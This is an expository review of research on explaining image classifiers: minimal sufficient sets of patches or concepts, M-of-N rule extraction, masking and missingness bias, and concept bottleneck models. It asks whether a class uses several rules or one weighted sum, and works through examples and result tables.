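In their example, a classifier guesses a listener's age group from whether they like each of four radio stations. One listener likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth, and the classifier predicts "young". The listener's four answers are worth 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and the shortfall is 12.26. The first two answers add up to 12.33, which is just enough. If either is left out, the remaining answers can't make up the shortfall, so this listener has exactly one minimal sufficient set.

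A few dominant weights can thus give a single explanation, while even weights give ten or 126. Marques-Silva and colleagues also provide a method for listing all the sets. It finds each one quickly, but there may be an enormous number of them.

### Rules that count

Researchers had this problem long before anyone used named objects to explain how photographs are classified. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) wanted to turn small networks that classified DNA sequences back into rules. The standard method looked for every set of inputs that was enough to switch a unit on and wrote each set as a conjunction. It produced an average of 322 rules for recognizing promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, and 364 for finding where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences.

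They noticed that many of these conjunctions were fragments of one counting rule. In one of their examples, four conjunctions became "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". They called rules of this kind M-of-N rules, and developed a method to extract them directly:

1. Group the connections into a unit that have similar weights, and give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
2. Remove groups that never affect whether the unit switches on.
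3. Adjust the thresholds by further training, with the weights fixed.
4. Write each unit as a rule about how many members of each group are present.

M-of-N rules include ordinary conjunctions (all N of N) and plain lists of alternatives (1 of N). Any M-of-N rule can also be written as a list of conjunctions, but the list can be much longer. One rule in the study gives 5.1 points for each of four conditions and 3.5 for each of three others, and applies when the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik rewrite it as three M-of-N rules. Writing it as plain conjunctions would take 19: 6 that combine two of the first four conditions, 12 that combine one of those four with two of the other three, and 1 that combines all three of the others.

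For promoters, a network trained on all the examples gave nine M-of-N rules, though several still contained weights. In repeated trials, M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples, while the conjunctions agreed on 87%. On the other task, the figures were 93% and 86%. The conjunctions did worse partly because the program limited how many it searched for, and a complete list would have been even longer.

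Counting also suits the biology, because a protein can attach to a promoter at several places and the gene becomes active if enough of these bonds form. Towell and Shavlik suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest. They also used two artificial problems about cartoon figures. The first can be solved with four conjunctions, including "round head and round body" and "red jacket". The second is to decide whether a figure has exactly two of six properties, which takes either 15 conjunctions of six conditions each or the single rule "at least two and not at least three". In an earlier comparison of learning programs, nine out of 23 solved the first problem perfectly, but only four out of 25 solved the second.

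"Exactly two" is not a weighted sum with one threshold, because a third property counts against the answer. Rewriting the four conjunctions as a counting rule has no benefit. A fair account of a classifier may need both counting rules and conjunctions.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN, a program that combines M-of-N rules with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each question can be whether at least M of N conditions hold. TREPAN makes up new inputs, runs the network on them, and chooses questions that help the tree reproduce the network's answers, all without looking inside the network. On four tasks with medical, political and DNA data, the trees agreed with their networks on 86–96% of new examples.

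For the task of finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, three programs gave these results:

| Program | Learns from | M-of-N questions | Questions in the tree | Conditions in those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | the data | no | 155 | 155 |
| ID2-of-3 | the data | yes | 66 | 455 |
| TREPAN | the network | yes | 10 | 36 |

M-of-N questions alone don't guarantee a shorter description. ID2-of-3's tree, which uses them, has fewer than half as many questions as C4.5's but three times as many conditions. TREPAN's tree has few of both, probably because TREPAN could query the network for as many examples as it needed, and because Craven and Shavlik limited the tree to 15 questions.

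### Counting rules inside image networks

Odense and d’Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried M-of-N rules on image classifiers. They looked for a rule for each unit in terms of the units that feed into it, and balanced the rule's errors against its complexity. Their measure of complexity starts from the length of the rule when written out as conjunctions:

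length = M × (number of ways to choose M things from N)

"Three of five" has a length of 3 × 10 = 30, and "five of nine" has a length of 5 × 126 = 630. The length of a counting rule is therefore the length of the whole list it replaces, although a person only has to remember two numbers and the members of the group.

The number of rules needed to describe one unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothes depends on how much error is allowed. The most accurate rule was "5 of 13", with an error of 0.025%, but writing it out would take 1,287 conjunctions, each a separate rule. "3 of 4" takes four conjunctions and has an error of 0.043%, while a single condition has an error of 0.13%.

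In the middle layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both short and accurate. They suspect that many inputs matter too little to include individually but matter together, as in a weighted sum with many small terms. Short rules did much better at the last layer, with accuracies of 98.7–99.9% on three image collections of handwritten digits, clothes and faces. These accuracies somewhat overstate how good the rules are, since a rule that never recognized a particular digit would be right about 90% of the time. But in a network whose earlier layers had first learned to reconstruct images without labels, no rule of any length described the last layer accurately.

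The conditions in these rules are states of internal units, which have no names. A short rule about three units can be restated as a short rule about beds and walls only if the units correspond to those concepts.

### How quickly confidence falls when patches disappear

Jiang and colleagues looked for the difference between "or" and gradual addition in larger networks. They ran Shitole and colleagues' search for minimal sufficient sets, with the same 49 patches and 90% threshold, on the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They then removed patches from each set, one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that kept at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of the network's confidence. They call these smaller sets sub-explanations.

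If the patches in a set work like a strict "and", removing one should make the confidence drop sharply, and there will be few sub-explanations. If each patch adds some evidence, the confidence should fall gradually as patches are removed, and there will be many sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its confidence falls gradually, and disjunctive if it needs only a few patches at a time but can use any of several combinations.

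| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations that keep 80% | Sub-explanations that keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |

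VGG19 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with some design ideas taken from transformers. The distilled version of DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

Swin-T has only slightly more sufficient sets per image than VGG19 but 22 times as many sub-explanations at the 50% level, so counting only the sufficient sets would make the two networks look similar. The distilled DeiT-S has more sufficient sets than the ordinary one but only a fifth as many sub-explanations, so it seems to have acquired its disjunctive behavior from the network it was trained to imitate.

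To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed parts of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T and retrained them. Reducing the area each layer processes cut the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Changing the normalization, the step that rescales the numbers between layers to keep training stable, had a much larger effect. Both networks normally use layer normalization, which rescales a network's channels (its separate feature detectors) together, while batch normalization rescales each channel separately. Switching to batch normalization reduced the number of sub-explanations by nearly 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in the modified ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in the modified Swin-T. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in each case.

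They suggest that batch normalization lets a few large channels dominate, so that losing one feature matters more and the features behave "more like logical AND/ORs, rather than a linear sum". If so, whether a class seems to have several rules or one sum depends partly on the use of batch normalization, a technical choice unrelated to what the class depicts.

But the counts don't measure addition directly, because they use confidence, which doesn't rise in proportion to the class scores. Suppose there are two classes and each patch adds a fixed amount to one class's lead. If the lead is 4 with all the patches visible, the confidence is 98%. Removing a patch worth 2 leaves 88%, and removing one worth 4 leaves 50%. The evidence is additive in both cases, but the patch worth 4 looks like part of an "and". A low count can therefore mean that the network has strong evidence in a few places, without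 any true "or". The mixing test would be a better check, and the sufficient sets that Jiang and colleagues collected would be a good place to start.

A minority of images may also dominate the averages. ConvNeXt-T has about ten sets of about six patches, but an average of 5,360 sub-explanations. A set of six patches contains 62 smaller non-empty sets, so ten such sets could supply at most 620 sub-explanations. Either some images have much larger sets, or the program counts the same smaller set more than once when different routes lead to it.

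The size of the gap also depends on how the patches are removed. With grey patches instead of blurred ones, the average at the 50% level fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50, with its older training. The order of these networks changed little, but the differences between them became much smaller.

Jiang and colleagues warn that these are trends over thousands of images, and that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular image. Like Shitole and colleagues' figures, theirs come from unnamed patches and can't show how many rules "goldfinch" needs. The networks also date from 2014 to about 2022. The figures are still good evidence that networks with similar numbers of explanations can combine evidence in very different ways.

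### Contributions that add up exactly

A newer design makes the evidence add up by construction. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built image classifiers that pass their internal representation through a layer of learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow", before scoring the classes. Only a few of the thousands of concepts are active at any position in an image. The layers have no constant terms, so the class score is exactly

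score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

where each contribution is the concept's activation multiplied by a weight, added up over all positions in the image. For one school bus, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score. Accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of the same networks without the concept layer.

This sounds like a weighted-sum rule for each class, but the weights change from image to image. They depend on which concepts are active, and that leaves room for "and" and "or". Let a, b, c and d equal 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose a class has the score

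ab + cd = (b/2)·a + (a/2)·b + (d/2)·c + (c/2)·d

The expressions in brackets are the weights. In an image with all four concepts, each contributes one half, for a score of 2. The score is 1 if only a and b remain, but if only a and c remain, every contribution is zero and so is the score. With a threshold of one half, the score implements the true "or" from the mixing test, even though the contributions add up exactly to the score in every image.

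The exact sum still shows what mattered in one decision. In a basketball photograph that their network had labelled "volleyball", Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that concepts such as balls and jerseys had contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. When they removed concepts in order of contribution, the class score fell faster than when they used other measures of importance. In the earlier layers, much of the fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but ranking by contribution was still the best method when those concepts were left in place.

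Removing concepts in order shows that the ranking is good, but not that the evidence is additive. Removing two concepts separately and then together would test additivity. In a fixed weighted sum, removing both lowers the score by the sum of the two separate drops. In the example with all four concepts present, removing either concept a or concept b alone lowers the score by 1, but removing both also lowers it by 1 instead of 2.

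## Does the variety come from the model or from the method?

If two bedroom photographs get the rules "bed" and "wall and bed", the network may have treated them differently, or the procedure for finding rules may have turned a trivial difference into two rules. Researchers have to choose a pass mark, a way to erase concepts, a vocabulary and a search method, and any of these choices can split one rule into several. Canizales and colleagues, for example, got very different rules from the same images just by changing how they erased concepts.

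### The pass mark

Suppose a photograph has a "bedroom" score of 10, and blurring everything except certain objects gives these scores:

| Left visible | Score | At least 90%? | At least 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed and wall | 9.6 | yes | yes |
| bed | 9.3 | yes | no |
| wall | 4.0 | no | no |

For the same network and photograph, the rule is "bed" with a pass mark of 90% and "bed and wall" with 95%. Rathore and Tadepalli used 90% and Vasu and colleagues used 95%, so the two teams could have found different rules even for the same network.

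A pass mark can also give two nearly identical photographs different rules, for example when the bed alone keeps 95.1% of the score in one and 94.9% in the other. This may explain part of Vasu and colleagues' bedroom list, in which "bed" and "wall and bed" have almost equal shares. Plotting how much of the score the bed keeps in each photograph would help to settle this. Two separate clusters would suggest a real difference, while a single cluster around 95% would suggest that the pass mark had split one rule into two.

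Percentages of a raw class score can also change when the prediction and confidence don't. Adding 10 to every class's score changes neither the prediction nor the confidence, because both depend only on the differences between scores. But the photograph in the example would then score 20 in full and 19.3 with the bed alone, which is 96.5%, so "bed" would pass at 95% too. Tests based on confidence avoid this problem.

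Researchers can repeat a search at several thresholds and see which results hold at all of them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They looked for small sets of pixels that kept a network's confidence above a threshold. At every threshold, the sets were larger for images the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified. Plotting the number of rules per class against the threshold would similarly be more informative than reporting a single count.

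### Pictures with parts missing

Most networks learn from whole photographs, so a mostly blurred or blacked-out one is unlike their training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", among other things, seemingly classifying the pattern of black squares. Across many ImageNet photographs, its labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones by the time a quarter of the picture was black.

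They also ran LIME on the same images with eight mask colours. For the ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked highest with one colour matched its top regions with another hardly better than random regions would.

The problem also affects newer networks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.

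This kind of bias could put an object in a rule for the wrong reason. A wall often fills much of a bedroom photograph, so leaving it visible means blurring much less of the picture. "Wall and bed" may pass where "bed" fails only because the picture looks more normal. Vasu and colleagues could check this by leaving an equally large random part of the photograph visible instead of the wall.

Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways. They used a vision transformer, which let them leave patches out instead of painting over them, and it usually kept its original label even with large parts of the image missing. They also retrained the ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, which made it much more stable. But retraining produces a different network, whose rules may not be those of the original.

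Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adjust its class scores with a linear formula, which they fit so that masked images get the same labels as the intact ones. This removed much of the bias, often more than modifying a transformer to ignore the masked patches did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. However, they fit the formula to the intact image's label even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction could hide some cases in which the missing part mattered.

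### Confident answers from meaningless fragments

Carter and colleagues found that networks can also classify masked images correctly and confidently for reasons people would not recognise. They kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and blanked the rest. Networks trained on whole images classified these fragments about as accurately as the originals, and with slightly more confidence. Four people were right 19% of the time on the same task, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a network needed only 9% of the picture on average to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate's outline and the table.

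Carter and colleagues tested whether the fragments were an artefact by training new networks only on fragments. One network design classified the fragments of new images with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% when they trained and tested it on whole images. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, its accuracy was only 51%. They conclude that the fragments contain real patterns in the data.

That evidence is weaker than it looks because a network that had seen the whole image selected which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels could reveal the label. The Oregon State team softened the edges of its blurring to avoid a similar problem.

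The fragments depended on the network. One network classified the fragments chosen with it at 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them. The fragments also depended on the search program. In one case, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom of the image because of how the program broke ties. A faster version of the search found different sets, with many pixels near the edges. All of these sets passed the test, so none was wrong, but their variety partly reflects the search, as with Canizales and colleagues' cars.

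Named objects are much larger than these fragments, and people can understand a bed as a reason for "bedroom". But the network might be responding to a few pixels inside the bed's outline, and an explanation that names the bed would not show that.

### Words missing from the vocabulary

Suppose a network recognises bedrooms by their pillows, but the vocabulary has no word for "pillow". In some photographs the pillows lie within the outline of the bed, and in others within the outline of a sofa. The search would return two rules, "bed" and "sofa", even though the network uses only one.

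*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* shows how much the choice of labelled photographs can matter. Its team explained one scene classifier twice with the same method, using ADE20K photographs and labels the first time and another collection, Pascal, the second time. The method fits a weighted sum of concepts to the classifier's predictions. These were the concepts with the largest weights:

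| Class | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Only "bed" appears in both bedroom lists, and the two lists for the hockey arena have nothing in common. The team also used each collection to name 123 of the network's internal units, and 60 of the units got very different names. One unit was named "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal.

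The two collections show different things; dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20K. The team therefore recommends using labelled photographs that resemble the network's training data. This would rule out some of the worst explanations, such as the one for the hockey arena, but it wouldn't add a word that the labels lack.

The method matters as well as the vocabulary. In another weighted sum for "bedroom", the same team gives a bed 4.2 points, a sofa −1.3 and a wall −0.3. Vasu and colleagues, who also used ADE20K, found "wall and sofa" to be a sufficient set in 5% of bedrooms. The two studies used different networks, but both results could be true of the same network. Because sofas are more common in living rooms, they go with a lower "bedroom" score across many photographs, but a sofa in a particular bedroom may still raise that photograph's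 score.

Some concepts may also be poor candidates for explaining a class. The team found that "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom". A network that can't reliably recognise a shower is unlikely to use showers to recognise bathrooms.

### Relations missing from the vocabulary

A list of objects also leaves out how they are arranged. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, developed a method called CoReX to include this information. It works as follows:

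1. Find the units in the network's last convolutional layer that contributed most to the class, and treat each one as a concept.
2. Mark where each concept appears in the photograph.
3. Record relations between these areas, such as "above" or "right of".
4. Use a rule-learning program to find rules that hold for the images the network puts in the class, but not for the others.

One of the rules for telling teapots from vases is that the spout is to the right of the handle. This holds only for teapots that face right, so those that face left need another rule. If the vocabulary included "on the opposite side from", one rule could cover both. The need for two rules would then come from the available relations, not from a difference in how the network handles the two groups.

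CoReX also shows that a rule can fit a network's answers without being the reason for them. For teapots and vases, the rules agreed with the network on 99.7% of the images. Finzel and colleagues then switched off the units that appeared in the rules, along with those they considered irrelevant. The network still classified every training image correctly, so the remaining units were evidently enough.

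In another experiment, a rule for recognising women's faces used an artefact at the border of the image. When Finzel and colleagues banned it, the program found other rules that covered all the previous examples except one outlier. More than one list of rules can therefore fit a network equally well. However, two different rule-learning programs produced rules with similar concepts, so the choice of program doesn't always determine the concepts.

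### Rotated and noisy images

An explanation may be unreliable if a slight change to the image completely alters it. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), from the same university as CoReX, tested this on images of teapots and vases. Its method pairs each image with the most similar image from the other class and lists the concepts that appear in only one of the two. The team grouped these concepts, which are again internal units, by how much they contributed to the prediction, then compared the length of each explanation before and after changing the image.

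| Contribution of the concepts | Rotated by 180° | Rotated by 10° | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| very strong | no significant change | changed | changed |
| strong | no significant change | changed | changed |
| low | no significant change | changed | changed |
| very low | changed | no significant change | changed |

Surprisingly, turning an image upside down had less effect than tilting it slightly. The team suggests that some concepts, such as a vertical handle, look similar upside down. Another possible reason is that a half-turn only rearranges the pixels, while a small tilt also blurs them and leaves empty corners to fill.

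These results are hard to interpret because the study measured only the length of the explanations. An explanation could have 17 concepts both before and after, even if every concept had been replaced. It is also unclear whether noise shortens or lengthens the explanations, because the study reports shortening in one place and lengthening in another.

Noise can alter what a network responds to, and a good explanation should then change as well, so even a complete change in the concepts would not prove that the method was at fault. A fairer test would use only altered images whose class scores and internal representation stay nearly the same.

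### When another object lowers the score

Many searches assume that the network is monotone. Kelly and Chockler found that this was false for the washbasin photograph as well as the ladybug. Adding the rest of the washbasin photograph to one part of it lowered the network's confidence from 0.76 to 0.6, even though the network labelled the rest "washbasin" when it was shown alone.

Such dips can cause a search to report the wrong rule. Suppose the pass mark is 9.5 and a photograph gives these scores:

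| Left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| bed, desk and lamp | 9.7 |
| bed and lamp | 9.3 |
| bed and desk | 9.2 |
| desk and lamp | 5.0 |
| bed | 9.6 |

A program that starts with all three objects and tries removing one at a time will stop immediately, because no pair is enough. It returns "bed, desk and lamp", although the bed alone is enough. In a similar photograph without the dip, it would return "bed", and the class would seem to need two rules.

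A search that builds sets up from single objects can fail differently. If adding a second object lowers the score, the program may drop the set before trying a third that would have raised the score over the pass mark.

Kelly and Chockler's programs don't rely on the assumption, and they take about six seconds per image on a ResNet-50. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which has to preserve the label under several kinds of masking, such as laying the set over other photographs. A set that passes is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one mask, though it could still fail under an untested mask.

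### Formulas with a guarantee

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid masking altogether. They produce formulas that guarantee the class for every input that satisfies them. Their method starts from a single image:

1. Write the whole network as a set of logical statements, and add the statement that the class is not the one the network gave.
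2. Add the exact value of every pixel in the image. The statements now contradict one another, and a program called a solver proves it.
3. Use the proof to replace the exact pixel values with a looser condition that still produces a contradiction.

No input that meets the looser condition can belong to another class, so the condition is a guaranteed reason for the class.

The proof can be very slow because the solver may have to consider two cases for every hidden unit. The unit outputs a weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. To save time, Kolárik and colleagues can add a condition to the formula that fixes each unit to the case that applies to the original image.

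They illustrate this with a tiny network that has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 4. Its two hidden units are

u = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) and v = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

and it chooses class 1 when u ≥ 4v. For the input (1, 1, 3), u is 5 and v is 0. Fixing both units to these cases gives the formula

2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃

Every input that satisfies the formula has v = 0 and therefore belongs to class 1. The input (3, 4, 0) also belongs to class 1, since u is 6 and v is 1, but it doesn't satisfy the formula. With the units fixed, class 1 needs a second formula for the case where v is above zero.

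Yet one weighted sum describes the whole class. When v is above zero, u ≥ 4v means 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which simplifies to

6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂

When v is zero, x₂ is at most x₁ + x₃, so this inequality holds automatically. The class needs only one rule, which the method has split in two. So even if each formula is guaranteed to be correct, the class may not need several of them.

Leaving the units free could avoid the split, but it makes the proof harder. In tests on small networks that predict heart-attack risk, leaving them free didn't help, because the formulas with every unit fixed covered everything that the formulas with free units did.

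The guarantee requires a lot of computation. The image networks in the tests had up to 14 layers, mostly with 50 units each, and classified small pictures of digits, objects and traffic signs. Kolárik and colleagues allowed 10 to 15 minutes for each explanation, and some attempts still ran out of time. A single formula can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. The fastest setting usually covered only the original image. In theory, the method should also work for convolutional networks, but Kolárik and colleagues leave those to future work.

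The formulas also refer to pixels rather than concepts such as beds and walls. A program can use a formula to show how far each pixel of a handwritten digit could darken without changing the label, but nobody could read the formula itself.

### Controls that would separate model from method

As a control, Vasu and colleagues could explain the same photographs with two masking methods, blurring the hidden objects in one run of their transformer and leaving out the corresponding patches in the other. They could then measure how much the rules differ between methods for the same photograph, and between photographs for the same method. If changing the method altered the rules as much as changing the photograph did, the variety would be weak evidence about the network. Repeating the search at several thresholds would show how much of the variety comes from the choice of threshold.

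Another control is to use a classifier whose rule is already known. Finzel and colleagues came close to this with pictures of faces. In one class, the eyes, nose and mouth were in their normal places, and in the other, they were mixed up. A person can state the difference in one sentence, but the rules that CoReX found on the training images involved 44 of the network's units. This doesn't prove that the method created the complexity, because several units may respond to the same part of the face, and the network might have learned something more complicated than the rule its designers had in mind.

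Building the rule into the classifier itself would be safer. Researchers could take a network that detects objects and add a last step that applies a written formula, such as "bed, or wall and sofa". They could then run the usual search on this classifier and check whether it returns those two rules. A second version could give points for each object and answer "bedroom" when the total passes a threshold. If the search returned 20 rules for both versions, a list of 20 rules for an ordinary network would not be evidence that the network has several rules.

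## Classifiers built to hold several rules for a class

Several research teams have built classifiers around written rules, mostly to make decisions easier to inspect rather than to test explanation methods. The number of rules per class is a setting in these classifiers, so a researcher can change it and measure the effect on accuracy.

Most of these classifiers are concept bottleneck models, which work in two stages. The first stage predicts which concepts on a fixed list, such as "red" and "round", are present in the photograph. The second predicts the class, such as "apple", from those concepts alone. The list is the bottleneck, because the second stage can't use anything it leaves out. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but they can later correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the class changes.

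In the simplest version, the second stage is one weighted sum per class. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps this design and still gives each image its own explanation, by comparing the image with an average one:

contribution of a concept = weight × (its probability in this image − its average probability)

Suppose "red breast" has a weight of −3 for some species and an average probability of 0.2. A bird that clearly has no red breast then gets −3 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.6 points towards that species. Two birds of the same species can have quite different concepts at the top of their lists, even though they share the same weights.

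### Formulas read off a table

In 2022, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network for each class. During training they penalized each network for spreading importance over many concepts. The penalty is the entropy of the importance shares, which is zero when one concept has all the importance and largest when every concept has the same. They then turned each network into a formula:

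1. For each image, record which of the important concepts are present and whether the network answers yes.
2. Turn every "yes" row into a conjunction, such as "black wing and not white belly". This is the formula for that example.
3. Rank the conjunctions by how many images they fit, and join them with "or" for as long as this makes the class formula more accurate on validation images.

Standard simplification can shorten the result. For example, "person and nose, or nose and not person" becomes "nose".

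The formula can have many clauses even if the network doesn't use several rules. For example, a network that applies the three-of-five counting rule still gets a formula with ten conjunctions.

On the CUB-200 bird collection, these networks were 92.95% accurate, compared with 93.10% for an ordinary network and 81.62% for a decision tree. Barbiero and colleagues report the formulas' length only in a chart, where they mark about nine terms as the most a layperson can handle. They describe the formulas as almost as accurate as those from decision trees and another rule-learning program, and far more concise.

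The formulas agreed with their networks 99.86% of the time. This is less impressive if the figure counts each species separately, because with 200 species a formula that was always false would agree about 99.5% of the time. The formulas also varied between training runs. Over five runs on different parts of the data, the concepts in the bird formulas were only 36% consistent. They were 100% consistent on the simpler task of telling odd digits from even ones, and there the method also found the known rule.

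### A memory of learned rules

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, made the rules part of the classifier itself. Their Concept-based Memory Reasoner handles an image as follows:

1. A neural network predicts which concepts are present.
2. The classifier has a memory with a fixed number of rules for each class, all learned in training. A rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant.
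3. A second network, the selector, gives each rule in the memory a probability for this image.
4. The classifier checks the rules against the predicted concepts. The probability of the class is the total probability of the rules that hold.

Suppose the memory for "bedroom" contains two rules, "bed" and "wall and sofa", and a photograph shows a wall and a sofa but no bed. If the selector gives "wall and sofa" a probability of 0.9, "bedroom" gets 0.9. If it gives "bed" 0.9 instead, "bedroom" gets only 0.1, even though the photograph satisfies "wall and sofa".

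When the selector settles on one rule, the memory amounts to a disjunction with an extra condition in each clause:

class ⇔ (rule 1 selected and rule 1 holds) or (rule 2 selected and rule 2 holds) or …

People can therefore check some properties before anyone uses the classifier. Debot and colleagues verified that a classifier for photographs of faces would never answer "wavy hair" for a face it had marked as bald, because every "wavy hair" rule that could hold included "not bald". This guarantee covers every image, whichever rule the selector picks. But it concerns the predicted concepts, so a bald person could still get the label if the first network failed to mark them as bald. The rules also can't guarantee that a face will get a label, because that depends on the selector.

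The team compared the memory with a single weighted sum per class and with an ordinary network that has no concepts:

| Task | One weighted sum | Memory of rules | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of two handwritten digits | 0.0% | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| The same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.0% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Odd or even, for coloured digits | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Three attributes of faces | 49.0% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
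| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | 45.2% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

The bird experiment used only ten species and a different measure, on which guessing scores 50. The weighted sum scored 50.6, the memory 60.1 and the ordinary network 64.1.

The digit totals look like strong evidence that some classes need several rules. A total of 3 can come from 1 and 2 or from 2 and 1, but swapping the second digits of these pairs gives 1 and 1 or 2 and 2, which total 2 and 4. By the mixing test, no weighted sum with a threshold can therefore determine whether the total is 3.

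However, the models in this comparison had to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each possible total. A classifier that picks the class with the highest score could manage with weighted sums. Let s be the sum of the two digits, and give each total k the score

k × s − k²/2

The score is always highest for k = s, and each score is a weighted sum of the digit concepts. The task needs several rules per class only if each class has to be judged without comparing it to the others.

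### What the memory learned

In every run, the memory contained all the correct rules for the digit totals and for odd and even digits. It also learned that colour was irrelevant to whether a digit was odd.

Debot and colleagues then limited the memory to nine rules per total, too few for a total of 9, which has ten combinations. The classifier compensated by merging rules. One rule for the total 3 covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, because it treated those digits as irrelevant. When the team added the missing rules by hand, further training turned the merged rules into correct ones. Only one test, on restaurant reviews, varied the number of rules more widely, and accuracy was about the same for every number tried.

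The rules can be very long because training favours rules that match the typical concepts of the images they cover. The rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 concepts to be present and the other 93 to be absent. A minimal sufficient set would leave out most of these conditions.

The number of rules can also be misleading. Only three of the seven rules for a negative restaurant review are informative. Of the other four, one always holds, and three never can because they require the food to be both good and bad.

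Rules like these reflect a more general problem, which the team describes in a proof. Suppose a memory contains three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present and one that requires every concept to be absent. The selector can produce a yes by choosing the first rule and a no by choosing whichever of the others fails. It can therefore give either answer for any image, and the rules explain nothing. With a single concept for faces, the classifier learned a memory of this kind and its accuracy remained high, so high accuracy is not evidence that the rules determine the answer.

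### What a single rule costs

A later model, described in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), uses several learned rules to predict many of the concepts as well as the class. For example, a rule might predict "danger in front" from "pedestrian present".

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, provide the best measurements of what a single rule costs. They kept the selector but let it choose between weighted sums or other formulas instead of conjunctions, and they tried one to five per class. They also tested the 2024 memory of conjunctions in the same way. The last column of the table is for a single neural network that predicts the class from the same concepts and can combine them in any way it likes:

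| Images and concepts | One weighted sum | Two weighted sums | One conjunction | Two conjunctions | One unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animals, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| 50 animals, 9 concepts | 74.2% | 97.3% | 74.1% | 96.5% | 74.5% |
| 200 birds, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 70.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.4% |
| 200 birds, 7 kinds of characteristic | 54.6% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 56.1% |
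| CIFAR-10, over 100 concepts | 81.5% | 85.5% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 81.8% |

With a full list of concepts, a classifier that uses a single weighted sum per class loses no accuracy on the animals and little on the birds. With only nine concepts for the animals, adding a second weighted sum per class raises accuracy by 23 percentage points. Going from two sums to five never raised it by as much as one point.

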